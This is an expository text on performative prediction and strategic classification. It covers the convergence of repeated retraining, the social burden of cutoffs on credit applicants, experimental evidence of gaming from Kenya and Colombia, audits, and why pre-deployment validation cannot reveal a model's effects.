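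The speed of convergence varies a lot within the permitted range. Starting from a distance of 0.267, a factor of one quarter brings the model within 0.001 of the stable one in five rounds. A factor of 0.99 takes 556 rounds, too many for a lender that needs a year of repayments for each round. Most institutions don't understand people's reactions well enough to simulate them, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one that does can run the rounds on a computer instead.

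*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rate for plain retraining is the best that can be guaranteed without further assumptions. For some problems that meet the theorem's conditions, the distance shrinks no faster than by a factor of εβ/γ per round.

### Three ways to fail

The school from the previous section, which helps only pupils whose forecast is below one half, shows why the data must not move too abruptly. After a first forecast of 0.4, the pupil graduates, so the best fit to the record is a forecast of 1. After that forecast the pupil fails, so the next forecast is 0, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No finite ε describes this response, because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

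Retraining can also fail to settle when people barely react to the model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is βyθ, θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the first model is θ = 0.5. The outcome is then 0.0005, which is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the loss is lowest at θ = 1, and the model jumps between the two ends from then on. The loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature, so even a tiny change in y can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other.

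Without strong convexity, ordinary supervised learning usually trains more slowly but still reaches the lowest loss. Repeated retraining may not converge at all. A common remedy is to add curvature to the loss with a penalty such as (γ/2)θ². In the straight-line example, each retraining then replaces θ with −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as this stays within the permitted range. The model settles at 0 if γ is larger than εβ, and otherwise it still fails to settle.

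A strong enough penalty would make εβ/γ small in many problems, but it also changes which model is stable. In the lending example, a very large penalty would push θ towards 0, so the bank would give every applicant almost the same prediction, and retraining would hardly change that prediction. For this reason, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding such penalties, known as regularization, can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

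The third failure occurs when the loss is smooth and strongly convex but people react too strongly. Suppose the loss is squared error, (y − θ)², and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Here β equals γ, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. If ε is exactly 1, the outcome is always one unit above the forecast, so no forecast is stable and retraining goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on without end. If ε is above 1, there is a stable forecast at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

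These examples prove that the conditions can't be dropped. Retraining may still settle down when a condition fails, though, because β, γ and ε are worst-case bounds and a particular population may be far from the worst case.

### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They selected 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record had 10 features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. The bank predicted default with logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

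In the simulation, applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but a cost function penalized them for changing their features. Under that function, an applicant's best response was to shift each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the score. The shift did not affect whether the applicant defaulted. The bank then retrained the model on the altered records.

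Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) repeated the experiment in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* and reported results for more values of ε. Retraining converged at ε = 0.01, stayed within a small neighbourhood without quite settling at ε = 10, and did not converge at ε = 100.

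The theorem covers very little of this range. Of the values of ε tested in the original simulation, only 0.01 was below γ/β. The features had a standard deviation of one, so at this ε, if the model gave a feature a weight of 0.5, applicants would move that feature by 0.005 standard deviations, which a bank would hardly notice. At ε = 10, the same weight would cause a shift of five standard deviations, yet the retrained model still stayed close to one place.

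The theorem is this cautious because it combines the worst case of each quantity. Here, γ includes only the curvature from the added penalty, 1000/18,357 or about 0.054, although the records also curve the loss in most directions. The theorem also covers the worst way the data could move for the bank, while in the simulation applicants changed only three features, and all changed them in the same way. A bank with ε above γ/β therefore can't conclude that retraining will fail.

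The simulation is weak evidence about real banks. It uses real records, but the applicants' reactions are simulated, and the researchers chose ε. It assumes that every applicant knows the model's exact weights and responds to them immediately. It also assumes that the bank learns every applicant's outcome, so there are no selective labels.

Retraining can settle on a poor model. In an experiment with synthetic data, Peet-Pare and colleagues found that it settled on a model that was right for about 89% of a majority group but only 54% of a minority group.

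### Smaller steps

Real training often changes a model gradually. In repeated gradient descent, the institution moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data, deploys the result, collects new data and takes another step. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges too, but only under a stricter limit on ε than for full retraining. They did not settle whether the stricter limit was necessary. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved that it was not. If the stable model lies inside the permitted range, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges whenever ε is below γ/β, the limit for full retraining. At or above γ/β, it fails on some problems with every choice of step sizes.

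Retraining in small steps can still settle down in some cases where full retraining doesn't. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes when a navigation service forecasts 30, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps away enough drivers to shorten the trip by two minutes. If the service forecasts 31 minutes, the trip takes 28. If it then forecasts 28, the trip takes 34, and a forecast of 34 leads to a trip of 22. The error doubles each time. If the service instead moves its forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest trip time, the forecast goes from 31 to 30.25, then to 30.06, and soon settles at 30.

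The small steps work here because the forecast is self-negating, which makes full retraining overshoot. They would not help in the self-fulfilling example, where every outcome is one unit above the forecast, because steps of any size would keep raising the forecast.

### Deploying every update or waiting

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining on samples gets close to the stable model if ε is below half of γ/β and each sample is large enough. But the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of features, because each sample has to resemble the whole distribution, so most data sets are too small.

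Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this requirement with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each case. This gives the institution a choice that doesn't arise in ordinary training. It can deploy every update immediately, which they call greedy deployment, or make many updates before deploying the result, which they call lazy deployment. Updating θ on the bank's own computers doesn't affect anyone or change the data until the bank deploys the updated model.

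Both methods converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β. With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the same rate as in ordinary training. But performativity reduces the effective curvature from γ to γ − εβ, so progress is slow when ε is close to γ/β. With lazy deployment, the data stay fixed between deployments, so the updates approach the model that full retraining would have chosen, and the method behaves much like repeated risk minimization.

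Lazy deployment needs fewer deployments than greedy deployment but more data. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 cases and 10,000 deployments to reduce the expected squared distance to 0.0001. If the number of cases between lazy deployments grows with the square of the round number, about 100 deployments are enough, but they take around a million cases. An advertising system that gets millions of clicks a day can collect the extra data quickly, whereas each new deployment can take substantial technical work and burden the people who have to adapt to the new model.

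In their experiments, greedy deployment did better when performative effects were weak, and lazy deployment did better when they were strong. This held in both a simple problem of estimating an average and the credit simulation, where they compared ε = 0.001 with ε = 100. The second value is far outside the range the theorem covers. In the simulation, they measured progress against a stable model found by running full retraining until it converged, which suggests that retraining did converge at ε = 100 in their setup. Peet-Pare and colleagues found no convergence at the same value, so the point at which retraining stops converging seems to depend on implementation details as well as on ε.

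### Populations with memory

The results so far leave out a population's memory of earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced the stateful extension mentioned earlier, which replaces the distribution map with a function T:

D_next = T(D_now, θ)

The function T describes how the population changes in one round. A settled state now consists of a distribution and the model that fits it best, where the distribution stays the same as long as that model is in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved that retraining converges to such a state under a condition on T similar to the limit on ε.

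In the coin example, memory slows convergence. Suppose that in each round, applicants' repayment rates move only halfway to the level the deployed model would eventually produce. As before, a bank that had long used θ = 0 deploys 0.2. The best fit in the next round is then 0.225 instead of 0.25, and in the round after that it is 0.241. The stable value is still 0.267, but the remaining distance to it is multiplied by 0.625 each round instead of 0.25.

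A bank that watches only the changes between rounds could easily misjudge how close its model is to the stable value. When it replaces 0.2 with 0.225, the model changes by 0.025, but 0.2 was 0.067 away from the stable value. Small changes may only mean that people are reacting slowly.

Slow reactions can also make retraining more stable. If drivers in the trip example adjust only halfway in each round, a forecast of 31 minutes leads to a trip time of 29.5 instead of 28, and a forecast of 29.5 leads to one of 30.25. Full retraining then settles at 30, although it diverged when drivers adjusted fully in each round.

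*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a special case in which the population consists of fixed groups, and each group's share changes depending on how accurate the model is for that group. This changes the mix of groups that the model learns from, but not the people within each group.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on the entire history of deployed models, and defines stability for the sequence of models instead of a single one. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose during its deployment. This is easier to achieve. The school example has no stable forecast, but if the school alternates between 0.499 and 0.5, the pupil graduates half the time. The best fixed forecast for those records, 0.5, would have done hardly better than the sequence. Full retraining makes the forecast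 alternate between 0 and 1, which is far from stable in this sense because every forecast is wrong.

The limit on ε is also looser if the model never affects part of the data. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the distribution is unaffected, the factor per round falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If a quarter of the data is unaffected, the limit on ε rises by one third.

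### Neural networks

The theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters θ, which rules out nearly all neural networks. Their loss has many minima as a function of θ, and very different parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions, which squared error is for any kind of model. It also assumes that the data distribution depends only on the model's predictions.

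In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter assumption about the data. They measure changes in the distribution with the χ² divergence, which compares the probability of each case before and after. It becomes infinite if a deployment produces cases that were impossible under the earlier model. The assumption therefore allows reactions to make existing kinds of applicant more or less common, but not to create new kinds. The credit simulation doesn't fit this assumption as it stands, because applicants shift their features to values that no one may have had before.

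They propose a different reaction that does fit. A person the model rejects draws new values for the changeable features from the original population and applies again, much as someone might rewrite a post that a social media filter blocked. With this reaction, their neural networks became stable classifiers in experiments on real data.

The guarantee is slightly weaker for actual networks. The proof of convergence to unique predictions requires that any average of two permitted prediction rules is also permitted, which isn't generally true for a network of fixed size. Without this condition, the proof only shows that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier. It also assumes that each round of training finds the lowest possible loss, which normally can't be guaranteed for a neural network.

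Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, set a weaker target than finding that minimum. They look for a model at which the slope of the loss, on the data the model produces, is close to zero. Gradient descent on that data would barely move the model, although a quite different model might fit the same data better. Even so, it is harder to prove that training reaches such a model than it is with fixed data. Gradient descent on fixed data follows the slope of one loss function, so the value of that function measures progress. When each deployment changes the data, there may be no single function whose slope the updates follow.

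Khorsandi and colleagues improved the convergence condition of Mofakhami and colleagues, then tried to improve it further by having the institution retrain on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds instead of only the latest data. Under their assumptions, this converges for values of their counterpart of εβ/γ up to about 1.155, compared with 1 for plain retraining. They also proved convergence for averages over more rounds, but two gave the best result. The gain in the guarantee is small, though they also saw faster convergence in experiments. The benefit of mixing rounds is easiest to understand when retraining overshoots, because errors in opposite directions then partly cancel.

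### Stable models that are hard to find

If retraining fails to find a stable model, probably no other method can find one efficiently in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such equilibria always exist, but researchers know of no efficient method for finding them and doubt that there is one.

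Finding a stable model remains hard even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model's parameters. It is also hard for an institution that knows the distribution map completely. The proof encodes an arbitrary problem from a known hard class in a population's reactions, so that any stable model for that population gives a solution to the original problem.

The value of εβ/γ at which the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. For a tolerance of 0.001, some cases with εβ/γ of at most about 1.07 are already hard. In a narrow range just above 1, efficient methods exist even though the convergence theorem no longer applies. Just below 1, plain retraining becomes arbitrarily slow as εβ/γ approaches 1, and other methods can reach an approximate solution much faster.

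A second result applies to an institution that doesn't know the distribution map and can only deploy a model and see which model retraining would return. In the worst case, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method it uses. Unlike the first result, this one doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

Both results concern the worst case the assumptions allow, and a real population may be easier. In the credit simulation, plain retraining came close to settling even though ε was far above the limit. If εβ/γ is above 1, retraining is not guaranteed to settle or to fail, so an institution has to retrain to find out.

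Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in standard strategic classification. They suspect that this case may be easier because the payoffs of the people and the institution have a particular structure. The problem is hard in a version where the institution also influences people's cost of changing their features, for instance through audits and penalties.

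## How do people change their behaviour in response to a classifier?

Strategic classification uses people's incentives to explain why the data move, whereas the theorems on retraining only limit how far they can move. In this model, people want a favourable decision, know how the institution makes it, and change their features if the decision is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change.

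### The game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-move game between an institution and the people it classifies. The institution first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. A person with features x can then switch to features y at a cost c(x, y), which the institution knows. People the rule already accepts change nothing, while those it rejects make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, if its cost is less than the value of being accepted. Game theorists call this choice the person's best response.

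In the model, people's changes are only for show, so the institution aims to make the decision that fits each person's original features. Hardt and colleagues also give the example of books at home, which parents could buy for a school application and leave unread in an attic.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff. Applicants with an original score of 600 or more repay, and everyone else defaults. Applicants can raise their scores, but this has no effect on repayment. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and each extra point costs $20 in fees and effort, so it is worth adding up to 50 points to get a loan. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above gets a loan, including people who will default. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only applicants who start at 600 or above get one, so the bank lends to exactly the people who will repay.

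The cutoff of 650 is the performatively optimal model because it leads to the smallest share of wrong decisions after applicants have reacted to it. In game theory this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who must commit first and knows how the other will respond.

The bank's problem is easy because only one number matters. Hardt and colleagues prove that it stays easy for a broad class of costs, which they call separable:

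c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The cost of changing features is an amount set by the new features minus a credit, c₁(x), for the features the person already has. People aim for the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts, and they are accepted if their credit is high enough. Any rule, however complicated, therefore has the same effect as a cutoff on c₁(x), so the institution only has to find the best cutoff. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this from a sample of past cases and comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. It works even if the true boundary between good and bad applicants is too complex for any efficient algorithm to learn in the ordinary setting, where people do not respond to the rule.

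Hardt and colleagues prove that with other costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means that there is probably no efficient method. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a weaker goal, finding a rule that the institution can't improve by small changes, also takes too long in the worst case, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

People's responses can also make a simple set of rules impossible to learn, however much data and computing time the institution has. Suppose each rule the bank could use accepts only the holders of one particular certificate, and for every possible group of applicants there is a certificate that all its members can obtain and nobody else can. The bank can then admit any group by requiring the right certificate. A few records would be enough to choose among these rules if applicants couldn't respond. When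 they can, some rule will fit any pattern of past repayments, so a perfect fit to the records doesn't help the bank predict whether the next applicant will repay. Separable costs exclude this case because they rank all applicants in a single order.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on real review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated how the spammers would respond. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. A spammer who removes a link to malicious software, for instance, loses a lot because the message no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates were quite wrong.

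### Who pays for the bank's accuracy

With a cutoff of 650, the bank makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants who start between 600 and 650 have to buy points to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. Someone at 625 pays $500, and someone at 600 pays $1,000, which is the loan's full value to them.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. If original scores are spread evenly from 550 to 800, the social burden is zero at a cutoff of 600 and $125 at a cutoff of 650. A cutoff of 625 excludes half of the applicants who would be accepted at 600 and then default, and its social burden is only about $31. The burden grows with the square of the increase in the cutoff, so excluding the last few defaulters adds the most to qualified applicants' costs.

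Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. They assume that moving to features that indicate a lower chance of repayment costs nothing, and that moving to ones that indicate a higher chance costs more the bigger the improvement. Under these assumptions, any rule more accurate than the ordinary cutoff once people have responded also has a higher social burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

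The bank might not reach 650 by retraining. At a cutoff of 625, applicants who started between 575 and 625 all end up with a score of exactly 625. Half of them will repay, so the bank gains nothing by rejecting them as a group. This makes 625 a stable cutoff, as is every cutoff from there to 650. Milli and colleagues show that stable rules form a range like this in general, with the performatively optimal rule at the top. They see this as a reason to prefer the lower stable rules, which impose less on applicants.

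The burden can differ between groups even if each point costs everyone the same. If one group's qualified members have scores from 600 to 700 instead of 600 to 800, half of them have to buy points to reach 650, and the group's average burden is $250 instead of $125. Milli and colleagues found the same kind of difference in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff widened the gap in burden between the groups at every cost per point they tried. The study used real scores and repayments but assumed the costs, and its data don't show whether anyone bought points.

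*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups with different costs. Suppose members of a second group pay about $33 a point, perhaps because they have less money or worse advice, so they can afford to add only 30 points. The table gives the lowest original score that can get a loan in each group.

| Cutoff | Group that can add 50 points | Group that can add 30 points |
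|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 570 |
| 630 | 580 | 600 |
| 640 | 590 | 610 |
| 650 | 600 | 620 |

A cutoff of 650 is right for the first group and 630 is right for the second, so no single cutoff is right for both. Hu and colleagues assume that the bank can't set a separate cutoff for each group, which is usually the case when the groups differ by race or another protected characteristic. At 650, the bank turns away the second group's qualified members between 600 and 620. At 640, it lends to some people in the first group who will default and turns away some in the second who would have repaid. Hu and colleagues prove that a sensible institution wrongly accepts people only from the group with low costs and wrongly rejects people only from the group with high costs. This also holds for rules with many features if costs are linear.

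If the two groups are the same size and have evenly spread scores, the bank makes the same number of errors at every cutoff from 630 to 650. Accuracy then gives it no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs, although they affect the two groups very differently. This changes if each extra point is harder to gain than the one before, which seems likely for a credit score. If gaining points is also harder for the second group by a fixed factor, the bank is most accurate when it uses the cutoff that is right for the first group, and its only errors are then rejecting qualified people in the second.

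Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the second group can make both groups worse off. Suppose the second group is larger, so the bank uses a cutoff of 630. A subsidy then lowers that group's cost to $20 a point. Members of both groups can now add 50 points, so the bank raises the cutoff to 650, which is accurate for both. A member of the second group who starts at 620 used to pay $333 for 10 points and now pays $600 for 30. Someone at 640 used to pay nothing and now pays $200. Nobody in the second group gains. In the first group, some people pay more and others lose their loans. Only the bank benefits, because it no longer makes errors. If nobody could buy points, everyone would be at least as well off as they are with the subsidy. Hu and colleagues found that this is true in many such cases.

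### Gaming and real improvement

All these results leave out applicants who gain points by putting their finances in order and so become more likely to repay. The bank would want to encourage this, but a rule that rewards real improvement might also reward gaming.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyses people who divide their effort among several activities. The institution classifying them sees only the resulting features. Suppose a bank scores applicants on their savings and on the share of their available credit they use. An hour of careful budgeting adds two points on each measure. An hour spent opening an unused credit card adds three points for credit use, and an hour spent arranging a short loan from a relative adds three points for savings.

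If the bank counts only one of the measures, gaming that measure earns three points an hour and budgeting earns two. If it counts both equally, budgeting earns four points an hour and either kind of gaming earns three, so applicants will budget. The bank can encourage real improvement here by choosing its weights carefully, although these may not be the weights that best predicted repayment in old records.

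Sometimes no weights can encourage budgeting. If each kind of gaming added five points an hour, an applicant could spend half an hour on each and gain 2.5 points on both measures, which is better than budgeting under any rule that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, an institution can't encourage an activity if people can get better features by moving their effort elsewhere. If no such alternative exists, a weighted sum of features is enough, so more elaborate rules can't encourage any activity that a weighted sum can't.

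Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always try to raise their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that people facing a cutoff invest only enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, so an applicant who is safely above the cutoff has no reason to keep improving.

To choose the right weights, the bank has to know which activities improve repayment. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. Suppose people with savings default less often. Savings might help them through a period of unemployment, or cautious people might both save and repay. The old records alone can't distinguish these cases. Rewarding savings would raise repayment in the first case but only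 produce more savings accounts in the second. A method that could reliably determine whether the bank should reward savings would therefore also determine whether savings cause repayment.

A bank that wants only accurate decisions still has this problem. It can't anticipate people's responses without knowing the cost of each change, and Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for constructing the cost functions that earlier work required.

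### When people don't respond perfectly

In the standard game, everyone knows the rule, calculates their best response and carries it out immediately. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption gives fragile results. It implies that scores will pile up exactly at the cutoff, with a gap just below it, but they point out that real data often have no such jump.

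They also show that stable rules disappear if even a small share of people don't respond. Suppose one applicant in a hundred never buys points, and the bank learns every applicant's outcome. At a cutoff of 650, these few applicants are the only people left with scores between 600 and 650, and all of them would repay, so a cutoff of 600 fits the records best. But if the bank uses 600, applicants who started between 550 and 600 buy enough points to reach exactly 600 and then default, so a slightly higher cutoff fits the records better. Any cutoff above 600 has the same problem as 650, because it rejects some unresponsive applicants who would repay. No cutoff is stable, so retraining never settles on one.

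The optimal rule also depends heavily on how many people respond. If scores are evenly spread and only 20% of applicants buy points, a cutoff of 600 wrongly accepts 20% of those who start between 550 and 600, while a cutoff of 650 wrongly rejects 80% of those who start between 600 and 650. The higher cutoff makes fewer errors only if more than half of applicants respond. So a bank that assumes everyone who could benefit will buy points could burden qualified applicants and also be less accurate. Jagadeesan and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the best rule under the standard assumption has the highest social burden among the rules that are best under a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour.

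In one proposed model, called noisy response, people act on an imperfect idea of the rule. Some applicants would stop at 640 and fail, while others would raise their scores to 660 when they needed only 650. Scores that had bunched at the cutoff then spread out, the population's response changes gradually as the bank moves the cutoff, and stable rules can exist again.

Mistakes can also be systematic. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2025), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh model people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies found evidence of these biases. The biases can help or hurt the institution, because the misdirected effort might go into a feature that hardly affects the decision or into one that distorts it badly.

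The outcome also depends on how quickly each side adapts. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance novelists who used private chat groups to exchange advice about gaming Amazon's recommendations. Such knowledge spreads gradually, and the institution can change its rule in the meantime. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that adapts more slowly in effect moves first. A bank that changes its cutoff once every few years moves first, as in the standard game, while a platform that retrains every hour is reacting to its users, whose habits change more slowly. Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can be better off when users move first.

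### Evidence from Kenya and Colombia

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested strategic classification on real people in Kenya. Lenders there offer small loans through phone apps that calculate a credit score from how someone uses the phone. As the apps spread, borrowers learned which habits raised their borrowing limits. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid each person weekly based on what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

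In the first phase, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change. After a week without incentives, they randomly assigned each person every week to either no incentive or an incentive for a single behaviour, such as three shillings for every text message sent in the evening. They also varied the amounts at random, and some participants lost money instead of earning it. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports that each US cent of incentive per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week. Each cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about half a person. Complex features, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. People who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour, so the difficulty differed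 between people, as Hu and colleagues assume.

Asking people how hard each behaviour was to change would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. According to the study's 2026 online appendix, answers to hypothetical questions implied that the number of texts received was clearly harder to change than the number sent, but in the experiment the two were almost equally easy to change.

In the second phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as a certain type, such as high earners. The researchers compared two kinds of rule. The standard rule gave the most weight to the behaviours that had best predicted the type when nobody had an incentive. The strategy-robust rule used the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour to predict how people would respond, so it gave less weight to the easier ones. Some participants knew only which type the app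 was meant to detect. Others also saw the exact formula, with sliders that showed how much they would be paid for different behaviour.

Showing people the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Designing rules to anticipate people's responses therefore removed about 59% of the loss (standard error almost 19 points). In this experiment, the approach reduced but did not eliminate the loss from gaming, which institutions often give as a reason to keep their rules secret.

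The study has the advantage that it paid real people real money, in amounts similar to typical digital loans in Kenya at the time. But its predictions were weak. In the 2020 version, twelve phone behaviours together explained only about 2% of the differences in income and in intelligence test scores, so a lender with better data might see different losses. When they joined, participants also discussed ways to change their behaviour. The researchers included this discussion to imitate what borrowers would eventually learn for themselves, but it probably made people respond more than they would to a new credit app. A small pilot of a real scoring system would probably understate how much people respond, because few people have a reason to adapt to a pilot.

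Camacho and Conover (2011) studied Colombia's poverty score in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. Households that scored below a threshold qualified for welfare benefits. Camacho and Conover compared the distribution of scores across years and found that a sharp break appeared at the threshold when local officials obtained the formula, with too many households just on the eligible side. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation amounted to about 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also relay anecdotes of families who hid possessions or borrowed other people's children to seem poorer.

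Few other explanations would produce a break at that exact score and at that time, although this was not a randomized experiment. The break is also the kind of pile-up that Jagadeesan and colleagues say is often missing from real data. A likely reason for it is that officials who knew the formula could alter a score precisely, whereas a family could only guess. Many of the people who changed the data were therefore not the people being scored. A model based on what poor households have the means to do would have missed the effort and risk that mattered, which were those of a dishonest official.

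### Audits

In Colombia and in some lending, people game a rule by making false reports. An institution can respond by checking some reports instead of raising its cutoff. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes the risk of an audit as the tool missing from the standard game. Estornell and colleagues had earlier studied audits as a way to make real improvement more attractive than misreporting.

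Suppose all the extra points in the lending example come from false statements. If the bank audits 10% of applicants and anyone it catches loses $5,000, a false statement has an expected penalty of $500. An applicant can then afford only 25 false points, and a cutoff of 625 is enough to keep out everyone who would default. If the bank audits 20% of applicants, the expected penalty is $1,000, as much as the loan is worth, so no applicant gains by lying. The bank can then go back to a cutoff of 600, where qualified applicants pay nothing.

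Unlike a higher cutoff, an audit can distinguish applicants who really have a score of 600 from those who only claim to. But audits cost money, and if auditors make mistakes, honest applicants risk being penalised too. Audits also don't help against gaming that involves no false statement, such as opening a credit card and not using it or filling an attic with unread books, because the card and the books exist.

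### Coordinated responses

In all these models, each person responds alone and treats the rule as fixed, but people can also act together to change what an institution learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a group whose members agree on how to alter their own data before a company trains on it. For example, freelancers on a job platform could insert an unusual character into their CVs and pair it with a particular skill, so that the model learns to associate the two. Any member could then get the model to predict that skill by including the character. The rarer the signal is in everyone else's data, the smaller the group can be, because the model has less other evidence about what the signal means. In experiments with tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, very small fractions of the participants were enough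 to control the model's predictions in this way. Bank applicants who coordinated could likewise influence where the next model puts the cutoff, instead of only buying points to move relative to it.

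## Why can data from before deployment not reveal a model's effects?

Before deploying a model, institutions usually test it on held-out records, a step called pre-deployment validation. These records contain no reactions to the model, because borrowers, drivers and doctors cannot react to it until someone announces or uses it.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, for a reason that takes four steps:

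1. Validation estimates a model's loss on the old distribution, the one that produced the held-out records.
2. What matters to the institution is the model's performative risk, its loss on D(θ).
3. The old distribution is the value of the distribution map for whatever model or practice was in use at the time. Many different maps share this one value and differ for every other model.
4. Apart from chance, any calculation on the old records gives the same result under all of these maps. The loss after deployment differs between them, so no such calculation can determine it.

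The first two steps only apply definitions. The third fails when someone already knows how outcomes respond to predictions. A weather forecaster knows that rain does not respond to forecasts, so only one map is possible and validation works. A bank does not know how its borrowers will respond. A larger sample lets it estimate the old distribution more precisely, but even an exact estimate gives only one value of the map.

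### Two banks with identical records

Suppose two banks have given every applicant the same forecast, a 50% chance of repayment. This is the model θ = 0 in the coin example. At both banks μ is 0.2, so 70% of applicants with a steady salary have repaid, and 30% of the others. The banks differ only in how borrowers respond to forecasts. At the first bank ε is 0.25, so forecasts fulfil themselves, and at the second it is −0.25, so they negate themselves. While θ is zero, the performative term εθX is also zero, so neither bank's forecasts have affected anyone and the two banks' records have exactly the same distribution.

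| Model θ | Held-out loss, both banks | Loss after deployment, first bank | Loss after deployment, second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.133 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.330 |

Both banks would choose θ = 0.2, which has the lowest held-out loss of all models. An analyst with unlimited records would predict a loss of 0.21 for each bank. After deployment, the first bank's loss would be 0.19 and the second's would be 0.23.

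Validation can also rank models in the wrong order. The model θ = 0.4 has a held-out loss of 0.25, no better than the constant forecast, so an analyst would see no reason to deploy it. Once deployed, it has the lowest loss of any model at the first bank, 0.17, but does far worse than the constant forecast at the second.

For every model in this example, the loss after deployment equals the held-out loss minus 2εθ². This gap grows with the square of θ because θ measures how far the new forecasts depart from the old constant forecast. The old records determine μ, and therefore every model's held-out loss, but they don't determine ε.

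The old records do not narrow the answer much. Repayment probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 for every permitted θ, which limits ε to the range from −0.7 to 0.3. The loss of θ = 0.2 after deployment could therefore be anything from 0.186 to 0.266, and the upper end is worse than having no model. This range also relies on the example's formula for how borrowers respond, and without it the loss could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.49. Someone who had never seen a repayment record could have given that wider range, because forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 give a loss of either 0.09 or 0.49 in every case.

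These figures are calculated from the published example of Perdomo and colleagues, using values chosen for illustration. They prove that validation can fail in this way but don't measure how often it does.

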